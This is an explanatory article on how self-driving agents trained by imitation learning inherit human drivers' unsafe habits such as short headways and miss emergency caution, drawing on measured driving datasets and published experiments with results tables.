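# How agents trained on human demonstrations inherit unsafe and unfair behaviour: the careless driver and other teachers

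## What an imitating agent is told, and what it is not

Imitation learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to do a task by copying a record of a teacher doing it. The teacher may be a person or another program. Engineers use this method for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs, mostly where good behaviour is easier to show than to define. The agent learns what the teacher did and has no separate information about what the teacher should have done. People may also want the agent to keep a safe distance, or to treat cyclists as considerately as drivers, but it learns to do so only to the extent that the record shows this behaviour.

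*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a car trained on recordings of a human who may drive incautiously. The agent would learn to drive like its teacher, which is good enough for some driving but fails in an emergency, where a driver has to act with extreme caution. The survey mainly classifies methods, test environments and metrics, and it does not test this example, so evidence for or against the argument has to come from elsewhere.

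### States, actions and the imitation objective

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car, this is its speed and position and those of the vehicles around it. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle or pressing the brake. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or, more strictly, to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, written θ. A trajectory is the ordered list of states and actions from a teacher's driving. A demonstration is one state from that list paired with the action the teacher took in it.

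Gavenski and colleagues write the training problem as

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\ \sum_{s\in\tau}\ \ell\big(\pi_\psi(s),\ \pi_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of recorded trajectories, $\pi_\psi$ the teacher's policy, $\pi_\theta$ the learner's, and $\ell$ a loss function, which is a formula for how far apart two actions are. Training goes through the recorded states, compares the two actions in each, adds up the differences and looks for the θ that makes the sum smallest. Nobody can read a human's policy out of their head, so in practice the recorded action stands in for $\pi_\psi(s)$. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. For continuous actions such as steering, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the squared distance between the two actions as a widely used loss.

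The formula contains recorded states, the teacher's actions and the learner's actions. It has no term for safety, fairness or anything else people might want from a driver. Suppose the teacher holds a steady speed close behind a lorry, with an acceleration of 0, where a careful driver would slow down at 1 metre per second squared. A policy that also holds its speed has a loss of 0 in that state, while a policy that slows down has a loss of 1, so the safer action is counted as an error. The loss would also be 1 if the teacher slowed down and the policy held its speed.

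An agent that copies its teacher state by state can fail to learn the purpose of the task. When actions come from a short list, the survey estimates the probability of an action in a given state as the share of recorded visits to that state in which the teacher chose it. Gavenski and colleagues apply this to a small grid with eleven recorded trajectories and one goal square. An agent that always takes the most common recorded move fails to reach the goal from half of the other squares. In one square the most common move is left and in its neighbour it is right, so the agent moves back and forth between them forever, even though a teacher made each of those moves. According to the survey, an imitating agent should learn to accomplish the task and not simply repeat actions, but the formula doesn't include that aim.

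### Scoring the behaviour instead

An engineer who wants safety to count can write a fitness function, a formula that scores behaviour, perhaps adding points for progress and deducting them for harsh braking or a collision. In reinforcement learning, this formula is usually called a reward function, and the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that raised the total. This is dangerous with a real car. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), adds that reward functions are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit a flawed one in ways nobody wanted. These difficulties are much of the reason engineers use demonstrations.

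Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. This is still imitation, because the demonstrations are the evidence for what counts as good. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a standard reference, the method assumes that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal under the reward function it infers.

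### Teachers and experts

Most of the literature calls the teacher an "expert", which implies that the teacher behaves well. Gammelli and colleagues assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal or at least good, and Santana's account of behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. Even work on safer imitation relies on good demonstrations. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a family of methods that build safety into the policy during training, and notes that they lower the risk of unsafe behaviour if the demonstrations are safe.

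Gavenski and colleagues use "expert" only for a policy that has been shown to be optimal, and call other sources teachers. They say data can be reliably treated as expert only if four conditions hold: the set of possible states is finite, the set of possible actions is finite, the state is fully observable, and the demonstrations cover every state. Noughts and crosses could meet all four. Driving on a public road meets none of them, since speeds and steering angles vary continuously, a parked van can hide a child, and no recording covers everything that can happen on a road. They concede that the conditions are too strict for most practical work, and they accept teachers for driving because optimal driving may be so hard to demonstrate. Optimal driving is also hard to recognise. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the best possible score is the number of time steps.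 Driving has no such simple measure for situational awareness, the driver's grasp of what is going on around the car, which Gavenski and colleagues describe as difficult to measure fully.

One common metric grades an agent on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. In the survey's example, the optimal reward is 100, the random policy earns 0 and the teacher earns 75. An agent that also earns 75 scores 1, which looks like complete success even though its reward is 25% below optimal. The same agent would score 0.75 if its teacher had earned 100.

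"Optimal" means little until someone states the measure. In the survey's definition, a policy is optimal for a given measure when no other setting of its parameters does better from any state. It may still do badly on a different measure. The policy that gets a commuter to work fastest, for example, may be among the worst at keeping its distance. Gavenski and colleagues also define a "theoretically optimal" policy, which is optimal under all loss functions at once. This seems too demanding to be as useful as the narrower definition, because whatever is best under one measure is worst under its negative.

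It also explains why the authors note that safe and fair agents are "not inherently suboptimal". A car that slows down outside a school is suboptimal if the measure is travel time alone, but it may well be optimal if the measure also includes the children's safety. The authors think it might be impossible to write the full measure down.

### Three ways for a goal to go missing

An unstated goal is something people want from the behaviour that the training signal does not specify and the demonstrations do not reliably show. The survey's example of the driver combines two possible causes of failure. The agent might fail in the emergency because its teacher drove carelessly, or because no emergency happened during recording, in which case even the most careful teacher would have left the same gap. The agent can also fail because the teacher took care but the sensors did not record it. These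 causes are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

A teacher who neglects a goal produces lapses, meaning actions that fall short of it, and the agent is trained to imitate them like any other action. In their list of open challenges, Gavenski and colleagues note that the teacher might not behave safely, which leads to an unsafe agent. More hours of demonstrations from the same driver do not help, because they add evidence for the habit. They suggest that agents might learn to tell safe demonstrations and teachers from unsafe ones. That would need some standard of safety from outside the demonstrations.

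Even good driving can leave gaps in what the demonstrations cover. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, observes that demonstrations without mistakes contain no corrections. A teacher who never drifts towards the kerb never shows how to steer away from it. The agent does drift, because it copies the teacher imperfectly, and each small error takes it further from the recorded states. Gammelli and colleagues call this build-up covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent meets. A low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, explains that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up. Emergencies are the extreme case because they are rare in anybody's driving. One established remedy is an algorithm called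 DAgger, in which the agent drives and the teacher then gives the right action for each state it reached. The agent is retrained with these answers added to the data, which fills the gap, although the answers come from the same teacher.

Even when the teacher makes no mistakes and the demonstrations cover every situation, the recording can omit information the teacher used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drones that film cars on a highway. The footage gives the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also reacted to. In a toy version of the problem, every quantity is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on both the visible traffic and the light. The driver always chooses correctly, for an expected reward of 1. Without the light, the data show only that the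 driver took each action half the time in each visible situation. An agent that reproduces those proportions exactly is choosing at random, so its expected reward is 0.5, and more footage would not change this. The paper proves that behaviour cloning is sound when the learner has access to everything the teacher's action depended on, and works out when imitation can succeed with less.

An imitating agent may also lack other information that its teachers had. Self-driving cars rely on cameras or on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Human drivers also hear horns and screeching tyres, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out that hearing helps them most in dangerous situations. If the data leave out the speed limit, the learner tends towards the teachers' average speed, according to *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence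 Relations* (2023). That average may be too fast for a street with a low limit, even if every teacher obeyed the limit wherever they drove.

Demonstrations record even less about the driver's attention. Two drivers who change lanes on an empty motorway, one after checking the mirror and one without, may steer identically. Their demonstrations are then identical, and the objective cannot favour either. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to recover some of this information. They recorded 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, along with where the drivers were looking, and added a term to the loss that pushes the network to respond to the same parts of the image. The improvement over plain behaviour cloning was 76% larger than that of the next best method. The method was aimed at a related fault called causal confusion, in which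 a network relies on something that merely accompanies the action, such as a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gaze carries information missing from the recorded actions, but it does not establish whether the agents also became more cautious.

A teacher that is itself a program may have information its student lacks. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule-based driver in CARLA that reads the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator, so it can drive successfully with very small safety margins. A student that copies those margins is in danger because it can only estimate these positions and speeds from camera and lidar data. The researchers limited the teacher to hazards within the student's camera view, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and made it leave more room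 for oncoming traffic at junctions, then trained the same student on the new demonstrations. The student's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on one with routes of about 150 metres. The teacher's own score stayed the same.

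## How a driver's carelessness passes into the learned policy

Human teachers leave small safety margins too. Researchers have measured these margins in the recordings that engineers use to train and test self-driving cars, and the measurements roughly indicate how much carelessness there is to copy.

### Rule-breaking in recorded driving

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to measure how closely drivers kept to two traffic rules. Waymo's self-driving cars collected the data by tracking the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around them in six US cities.

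One rule concerns headway, the time it would take a car to reach the present position of the car ahead. The researchers adopted the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the US, and scored a driver's conformity at each moment as

$$RC^{\text{dist}}=\begin{cases} \dfrac{c}{3v} & \text{if there is a vehicle within the distance } 3v\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed and $c$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead. A driver who follows 1.5 seconds behind scores 0.5. The other rule is the speed limit, with the score

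$$RC^{\text{speed}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{limit}}{v}\right)$$

so a driver doing 60 km/h where the limit is 50 scores 0.83. Bogdoll and colleagues averaged each driver's scores over a scenario, then averaged over the drivers in it, and finally over all scenarios.

Drivers' conformity scores averaged 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Over half of the drivers kept strictly to the distance rule, and more than 60% kept strictly to the speed limit. Almost 80% scored at least 0.75 for distance, which corresponds to a steady headway of 2.25 seconds, and hardly any scored below 0.4, which corresponds to 1.2 seconds. Almost all the speed scores were above 0.75, so few drivers exceeded the limit by more than a third.

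A car with nobody in front of it scores 1 on the distance rule, so some of the drivers who kept the rule had no chance to break it. The researchers left out cars slower than 5 km/h, and for the speed rule they also left out cars below 80% of the limit, so the 60% describes drivers who were already going fairly fast. A score below 1 is also not always a lapse. Some of the lowest distance scores come from perception errors, where the data show two vehicles overlapping. The three-second rule is demanding, since a driver who keeps a respectable two seconds scores only 0.67. Bogdoll and colleagues regard small deviations as socially accepted and useful for keeping traffic moving, and they want self-driving cars to have some of the same flexibility.

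Headways on motorways can be much shorter. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) analysed highD, drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, and found that 31% of the vehicles had a headway of 0.9 seconds or less at some moment. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Some of these drivers may have done nothing wrong, because another car had just cut in front of them. But 12.6% of vehicles stayed below the threshold for at least a second while moving faster than 30 km/h, and about 8.6% did so for more than five seconds, although the typical vehicle was in view for only 14 seconds. Average headways are longer, and *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean of 1.42 seconds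 on highways.

Short headways also seem to spread from one driver to the next. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) compares 1,024 episodes from highD in which the driver was being tailgated with 465 in which the car behind kept its distance. The tailgated drivers followed the car ahead more closely. A policy that copied them could learn to move closer to the car ahead when it is tailgated, although a tailgated driver has good reason to leave more room and avoid braking hard.

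Newer measurements cover other kinds of rule-breaking, but they are noisy. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, applied fixed thresholds to four datasets. The share of road users who went faster than 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, ranged from 0.84% in one part of nuPlan to 6.34% in one part of Argoverse 2. At most 0.42% came within two seconds of a collision. This measure assumes that both vehicles keep moving as they are, so it misses a driver who tailgates at a steady speed. The low figure therefore does not contradict the headway results.

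Kurenkov and colleagues also found that between 9% and 12% of road users in Argoverse 2 and in a dataset from Lyft accelerated or braked at more than 6 metres per second squared. Most of these high values are probably measurement error. In Kruber and colleagues' drone recordings of motorway traffic, only five of about 110,000 vehicles braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. City traffic involves more braking, but the share of road users above 6 was 0.00% in the only urban drone dataset among the four.

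Red lights raise a similar problem. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* that at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of the original data's nine-second scenes at junctions with signals. After they filled in missing signals and corrected wrong ones, the share fell to 2.9%. The true figure is uncertain because they inferred many of the lights from how the cars moved, assuming that most drivers obey them. That could hide real violations. Rates also differ widely between places. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of drone recordings from six junctions in four Chinese cities, gives a red-light running rate of 18.06% for motor vehicles at one junction in Chongqing. The violation labels come from automatic rules and have not yet had a large manual check.

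An imitating agent cannot distinguish a driver who ran a red light from one who passed a green light that the dataset wrongly marks as red, because both demonstrations pair a red light with driving on.

It also matters whose driving the agent copies. The company behind the nuPlan dataset told its drivers to drive naturally and safely. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the dataset, warns that most other datasets mix manual and automated driving, so an agent may imitate less desirable behaviour. But some researchers also train agents on the driving of people near the recording car, who received no such instructions.

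### What a copied headway does

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the follower keeps a headway of 0.8 seconds, which is a gap of 16 metres. The car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The follower can brake just as hard but starts one second later.

Once a car brakes, it needs $20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ metres to stop. The follower has already covered 20 metres at full speed during the reaction time, so it needs 45 metres in all. It has only 41: the gap of 16 metres plus the 25 metres that the front car moves while stopping. This leaves 21 metres for braking, and the follower hits the car in front at

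$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times 8\times 21}=8\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 29 km/h. With a headway of 2 seconds, the gap is 40 metres and the follower stops with 20 metres to spare. More generally, when both cars have the same speed and the same brakes, the headway has to be at least as long as the follower's reaction time.

Suppose we train one policy on a driver who keeps a headway of 0.8 seconds and another on a driver who keeps 2 seconds. If each policy reproduces its teacher's headway and reactions exactly, both have zero imitation error. They score equally well on the training objective, even though the one with the shorter headway crashes when the car ahead brakes hard.

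The danger is hard to see in the recordings because hard braking is rare. In Kruber and colleagues' study, only 0.9% of the vehicles braked at more than 1.5 metres per second squared while in view. A careless driver can produce hours of demonstrations without incident.

A computer can react faster than a person, but behaviour cloning does not supply the faster reaction. The teacher did nothing for the first second after the front car braked, so the policy has that delay to copy as well as the short gap. With a faster reaction, a headway that is careless for a human could be fine for a machine. If the follower started braking after half a second, it would stop 6 metres short of the car in front, even with the 0.8-second headway.

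Even an agent that doesn't imitate anyone can learn human headways. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent by trial and error, but based the headway part of its reward function on 1,341 recorded episodes of people following other cars. That part was highest at around 1.3 seconds, a typical human headway but well below the German recommendation of 1.8 seconds.

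### Careful and careless teachers together

Real datasets mix drivers. Suppose half of the demonstrations come from drivers who keep 2 seconds and half from drivers who keep 0.8, and nothing in the recorded situation shows which kind of driver it was. A policy that gives a single headway $h$, trained with squared error, has an average loss of

$$\tfrac12(h-2)^2+\tfrac12(h-0.8)^2$$

which is smallest at $h=1.4$. Nobody in the data drove like this, but in the braking example it works. The gap is 28 metres, and the follower stops with 8 metres to spare. The careful drivers have diluted the careless ones, who would have to make up more than five-sixths of the data to pull the average below the one-second reaction time.

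This protection depends on the follower's reaction time and headway. If the follower took 1.5 seconds to react, it would hit the vehicle ahead at about 5.7 metres per second with a headway of 1.4 seconds, while a headway of 2 seconds would still prevent a collision.

Other policies assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one at random. The best fit to these data gives each headway a probability of one half, so the policy is careless half the time, which matches the human mixture exactly. If it draws again for every car it follows, there is a 99.9% chance that it will have kept the dangerous headway at least once by the tenth car, whereas the careful half of the human drivers never did.

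The example simplifies a real system by treating the headway as something the policy chooses, when the policy usually observes the current gap too. Most demonstrations at a gap of 0.8 seconds come from drivers who are content to stay there, and most at 2 seconds come from careful drivers. A policy that fits the data closely could therefore behave like whichever group usually drives at its current gap. If another car cut in and left it a gap of 0.8 seconds, it might stay there.

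*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020) comes close to directly testing imitation of mixed teachers. The researchers used aggressive and timid driving in simulated situations where a collision was likely. Plain imitation produced mildly aggressive or mildly timid policies, and the more aggressive ones were faster but completed fewer runs. None learned when each style was appropriate, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose between the styles. This supports the idea that imitation blends its teachers' styles, although the scenarios were artificial and the two styles differed more than they would in ordinary traffic.

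Averaging can also create a danger that no teacher posed. Suppose an obstacle sits in the middle of a wide road. Half of the teachers pass safely 2 metres to the left of it, and half pass safely 2 metres to the right. If left is −2 and right is +2, the average is 0, and a policy that follows the average drives into the obstacle. Its average squared error is 4. A policy that always passed on the left would match half of the demonstrations exactly and miss the other half by 4 metres, for an average squared error of 8. The same is true of always passing on the right, so training to minimise squared error would produce the policy that crashes rather than either of the safe ones.

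A policy that draws at random does well here, as long as it doesn't draw again every tenth of a second. So averaging is safer for the headway but more dangerous for the obstacle, depending on whether the point between two human actions is safe. Choosing the most common action would avoid the obstacle, but would also copy the careless headway wherever most drivers were careless.

### Errors the learner adds

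An imitating agent also makes mistakes that its teacher never made. Many come from covariate shift, in which small errors build up and move the agent away from the recorded states.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a drive with $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's in a state the teacher visits. Then

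$$J(\text{learner})\ \le\ J(\text{teacher})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the learner can go wrong at any of $T$ steps, and in the worst case each error spoils all the steps that remain. If a policy makes ten decisions a second and differs from its teacher once in 10,000 decisions, the added cost is at most 1 over ten seconds and at most 4 over twenty, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit. If each error affected only its own step, the added cost would be at most 0.01 over ten seconds and 0.02 over twenty. A policy that can recover from its errors will do much better than the worst case.

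The formula also separates the lapses a learner inherits from the errors it adds. The cost can measure anything people care about, including unsafe headways. If every step with a headway below one second costs 1, a teacher who always keeps 0.8 seconds has a cost of $T$ over $T$ steps. A learner that copies this teacher perfectly has an $\varepsilon$ of 0 but the same cost. Better imitation reduces $T^2\varepsilon$ but not the teacher's own cost.

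Careful teachers can make the added errors worse because, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out, experts rarely come close to breaking a rule. A driver who always keeps a 2-second gap never demonstrates how to get from 0.8 seconds back to 2. Training only on the most careful drivers may therefore not solve the problem.

Causal confusion, as in the example of the dashboard indicator, is another error that comes from the learner rather than the teacher. A car's past motion is a common cause. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, watching for it to change, and the dataset records ten demonstrations a second. That gives 300 demonstrations of standing still and then one of setting off. A policy that always repeats its last action gets 300 of the 301 right without using the traffic light. Once it controls the car, it stops at its first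 red light and stays there after the light turns green.

*Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) reports that models given the car's past motion match recorded driving very well but perform worse when they actually drive. For this reason, the planner it uses, PLUTO, receives only the car's current state.

The teacher's corrections in DAgger help with both of these faults. The teacher tells the agent to steer away if it has drifted towards the kerb, and to go if it is still waiting at a green light. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in 2011 and showed that, with DAgger, the added cost can grow roughly in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that the teacher can recover from a single error at limited cost.

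But when the teacher is the careless driver, DAgger makes the agent reproduce the bad habit more reliably. When the agent drifts to within 0.5 seconds of the car ahead, the researchers ask the teacher what to do, and the teacher says to ease back to 0.8. After enough of these corrections, the agent can return to 0.8 seconds from any gap, including a safe one. In the formula, DAgger shrinks the term with $\varepsilon$ but leaves $J(\text{teacher})$ unchanged.

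People sometimes know how to drive more safely than they do, so a teacher asked about a dangerous situation may give a more careful answer than their own driving would suggest. The agent would then improve, but only because the teacher applied a higher standard when answering.

The limited evidence from a real vehicle fits this account. *HG-DAgger* (2018) tested a variant of DAgger in which a human driver takes over when the situation looks risky. The resulting policy had fewer collisions and left the road less often than policies from ordinary DAgger or behaviour cloning. Its steering was also 21.1% closer to human driving than that of the DAgger policy, but there was too little test data for statistical significance. A newer variant, *RoG-DAgger* (2026), takes its corrections from a program that steps in when ordinary braking is no longer enough but a change of path could still prevent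 a crash. The agent's standard of safety then depends on how well people designed that program.

DAgger also cannot supply information that the agent lacks. *IGDrivSim* (2024) restricts what a simulated car can observe while it learns from human drivers who saw more. Under this restriction, the car has trouble learning to drive well, particularly with behaviour cloning.

### Resembling human drivers and avoiding collisions

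If human drivers have lapses, an agent that drives more like them might drive less safely. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) compared several training methods and reported such a trade-off. The study used recordings from a single roundabout, with 1,200 scenarios for training and 128 new 15-second scenarios for testing. The agent controlled only how far the car moved along a fixed path.

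Besides behaviour cloning, they tested adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell the agent's driving from human driving and the agent is rewarded when its driving is classified as human. They also tested reinforcement learning with a simple reward that penalised collisions and gave a small bonus for speed. Their own method combined this reward with the one from adversarial imitation. For comparison, they included a driving program with hand-written rules. "Mixed training" in the table means that the agent practised both with cars that replayed their recorded movements and with cars that reacted to it.

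| Method | Distance from the human driver at 5 s | Distance at 15 s | Runs with a collision, replayed traffic | Runs with a collision, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7.57 m | 13.16 m | 86% | 82% |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.94 m | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.74 m | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed training | 3.26 m | 6.38 m | 17% | 21% |
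| Combined method, mixed training | 2.25 m | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |
| Hand-written rules | 5.12 m | 8.74 m | 24% | 20% |

Adversarial imitation matched the human drivers much more closely than reinforcement learning did, but it collided in more runs with replayed traffic (40% against 17%). Some of these collisions were unavoidable because the replayed cars could not react to the agent and sometimes hit it from behind. Counting only collisions in front of the agent, the rates were 30% for adversarial imitation and 10% for reinforcement learning.

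The collisions are mostly errors that the learners added, so they do not show that human driving is unsafe to copy. A perfect copy of the recorded drivers would have a distance of zero and presumably no collisions, since recorded datasets contain few dangerous demonstrations. Behaviour cloning had the most collisions and was also the furthest from the human drivers at both times. Neither measure would detect an inherited headway of 0.8 seconds unless the car in front braked hard.

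The rest of the table is further evidence against a fixed trade-off. The combined method did better than plain reinforcement learning on both measures when traffic was replayed. With reacting traffic, though, it collided in 32% of runs, compared with 21% for reinforcement learning with mixed training, so adding the imitation reward may still have increased collisions there.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its dataset was small and later systems are much better. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes later work at Waymo that combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of real driving. Adding the reward made the policy significantly more robust in difficult situations. Sonmez and colleagues note that imitation-based planners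 have begun to beat rule-based ones on the nuPlan benchmark.

That lead does not hold in every setting. In tests on ordinary scenes from *SinD 2.0*, a rule-based driver collided in 3.0% of runs, and the learned policies collided more often. In scenes where a collision was already close, the rule-based driver collided in 30.3% of runs and a learned model called QCNet in 98.3%. The comparison puts QCNet at a disadvantage, because it was built to predict traffic and the other cars replayed their recordings without reacting. *SinD 2.0* attributes the learned policies' poor results on the ordinary scenes to covariate shift and causal confusion, which are again errors of the learner.

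Sonmez and colleagues' experiment suggests that more varied demonstrations can reduce collisions even if nobody has checked that the drivers were careful. They trained PLUTO on the recording car's driving and then added the driving of nearby vehicles, favouring those that turned or changed lanes. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 83.9 to 91.3 out of 100 with 10,000 original scenarios, and from 91.2 to 93.8 with 100,000. Wider coverage seems to have helped more than any bad habits in the new data hurt, at least on this measure. PLUTO also checks its planned trajectories against hand-written safety rules, which may have filtered out some of those habits.

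The score for keeping enough time to avoid a collision was less encouraging. It improved considerably with 10,000 scenarios, but with 100,000 it only rose from 84.0 to 84.1. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drivers they copied may have been unsafe, and suggest that future work identify such drivers and leave them out.

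## Why caution in emergencies is missing from the data

Even careful drivers rarely have to show the extreme caution that an emergency calls for, so leaving unsafe drivers out of the data would not teach it to an agent. Kruber and colleagues found almost no hard braking in the motorway recordings they analysed. City driving is mostly uneventful too. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 8,000 hours, about half of it urban. Keeping to a lane makes up 91.8% of the dataset, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

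### How little an emergency counts in training

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers record 1,000 hours of driving at ten frames a second, and that the drivers meet twenty emergencies of three seconds each. If each frame is one demonstration, the emergencies fill 600 of the 36 million frames, or one in 60,000. A policy that chose the wrong action in all 600 but matched the drivers everywhere else would still be right in 99.998% of frames.

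Squared error gives large mistakes more weight, but the emergencies are so rare that they still add little to the average loss. Suppose the policy's acceleration is typically off by 0.3 metres per second squared in ordinary driving, for an average loss of 0.09. In the emergencies, the teacher brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the policy doesn't brake at all, so each of the 600 frames has a loss of 64. Averaged over all 36 million frames, they add only 0.001. Reducing the typical error in ordinary driving from 0.3 to 0.298 would offset that.

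Rarity also makes the training signal noisy. Training draws a small batch of frames at random, works out which change in θ would reduce the loss on that batch, makes a small change in that direction and draws again. With batches of 512 frames, fewer than one batch in a hundred would contain any emergency frame. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse the case where only a share $\rho$ of the frames is critical and the changes that the other frames call for cancel out on average. They compare the usual estimate of the best change, which uses all the frames, with one that counts only the critical frames. Both are correct on average, but their variances satisfy

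$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

If one frame in 60,000 is critical, the usual estimate has at least 60,000 times the variance. The result also assumes that critical frames require changes of the same typical size as other frames. A policy that fails to brake makes a large error, which requires a large change, so the true ratio would be lower. Liu and Feng conclude that a network would have trouble learning safe behaviour even if the data contained enough emergencies.

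### Which drivers have the emergencies

Careful drivers avoid many emergencies, so the recorded ones probably come disproportionately from drivers who reacted late or were inattentive. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h, a driver with a headway of 0.8 seconds hit the car in front even when braking as hard as possible. A driver with a headway of 2 seconds could have avoided the emergency with a firm stop, braking at 4.4 metres per second squared, little more than half as hard.

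Suppose careful drivers supply half of the 1,000 hours and have two of the twenty emergencies, while careless drivers supply the other half and have eighteen. The careless drivers then provide 90% of the emergency demonstrations, with few careful examples to offset their habits. If each of them reacts one second after the danger becomes visible, a third of their emergency frames pair a visible danger with no reaction, and the agent learns to delay as well as to brake.

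This is an inference rather than a measurement. Some emergencies are not the driver's fault, such as when a child runs into the road. A company can also weaken the effect by choosing which drivers provide the demonstrations. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used demonstrations from safety drivers, whom the company employs to sit in its test cars. But if such drivers are more careful, they should have even fewer emergencies to record.

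A careful driver often responds to danger before there is an emergency, for example by slowing down beside a parked van that might hide a child. An agent can learn this from recordings of ordinary driving. But it has little to copy once its errors have accumulated and it is closer to the van, or moving faster, than the careful driver ever was.

### Adding collisions and penalties

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo trained a network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving, with no real collisions. When trained by plain imitation, the network handled stop signs, red lights and lane following, but it often hit a car parked at the side of the road or got stuck behind it.

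The researchers therefore made up bad situations. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They deliberately kept the altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road. They also added losses for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user, or anything that wasn't road. In a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation losses so that the network could not improve its score there by copying.

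In 20 simulated scenarios with a parked car, the full version collided in 10%, while versions that lacked one or more of these changes collided in about half. In another 20, the car started off-centre approaching a curve, and the full version always recovered while plain imitation never did. But the full version was sometimes too aggressive, and in two scenarios it grazed the edge of the road while trying to get around a slow car.

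Bansal and colleagues also compared the two versions on 10,000 recorded examples without letting them drive. Plain imitation predicted the human's path more accurately than the full version, although it was far worse when it did drive. This fits the arithmetic above, since an average over mostly ordinary driving is a poor measure of how a policy handles hard cases.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, replaced the added losses with reinforcement learning. This is the Waymo work on more than 100,000 miles of driving, all in San Francisco, that Rahmani and colleagues describe. The training objective was a weighted sum of a reward and an imitation term. For collisions, the reward was

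$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\ 0)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so the agent lost nothing at one metre or more and lost 1 on contact. A similar term kept it away from the edge of the road.

To find hard scenarios, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a given ten-second recording. They then trained each method on all the recordings or only on the hardest tenth. A run in the table fails if the car hits something or leaves the road.

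| Method and training data | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, all data | 9.74% | 6.72% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour cloning, hardest tenth | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation, hardest tenth | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, hardest tenth | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
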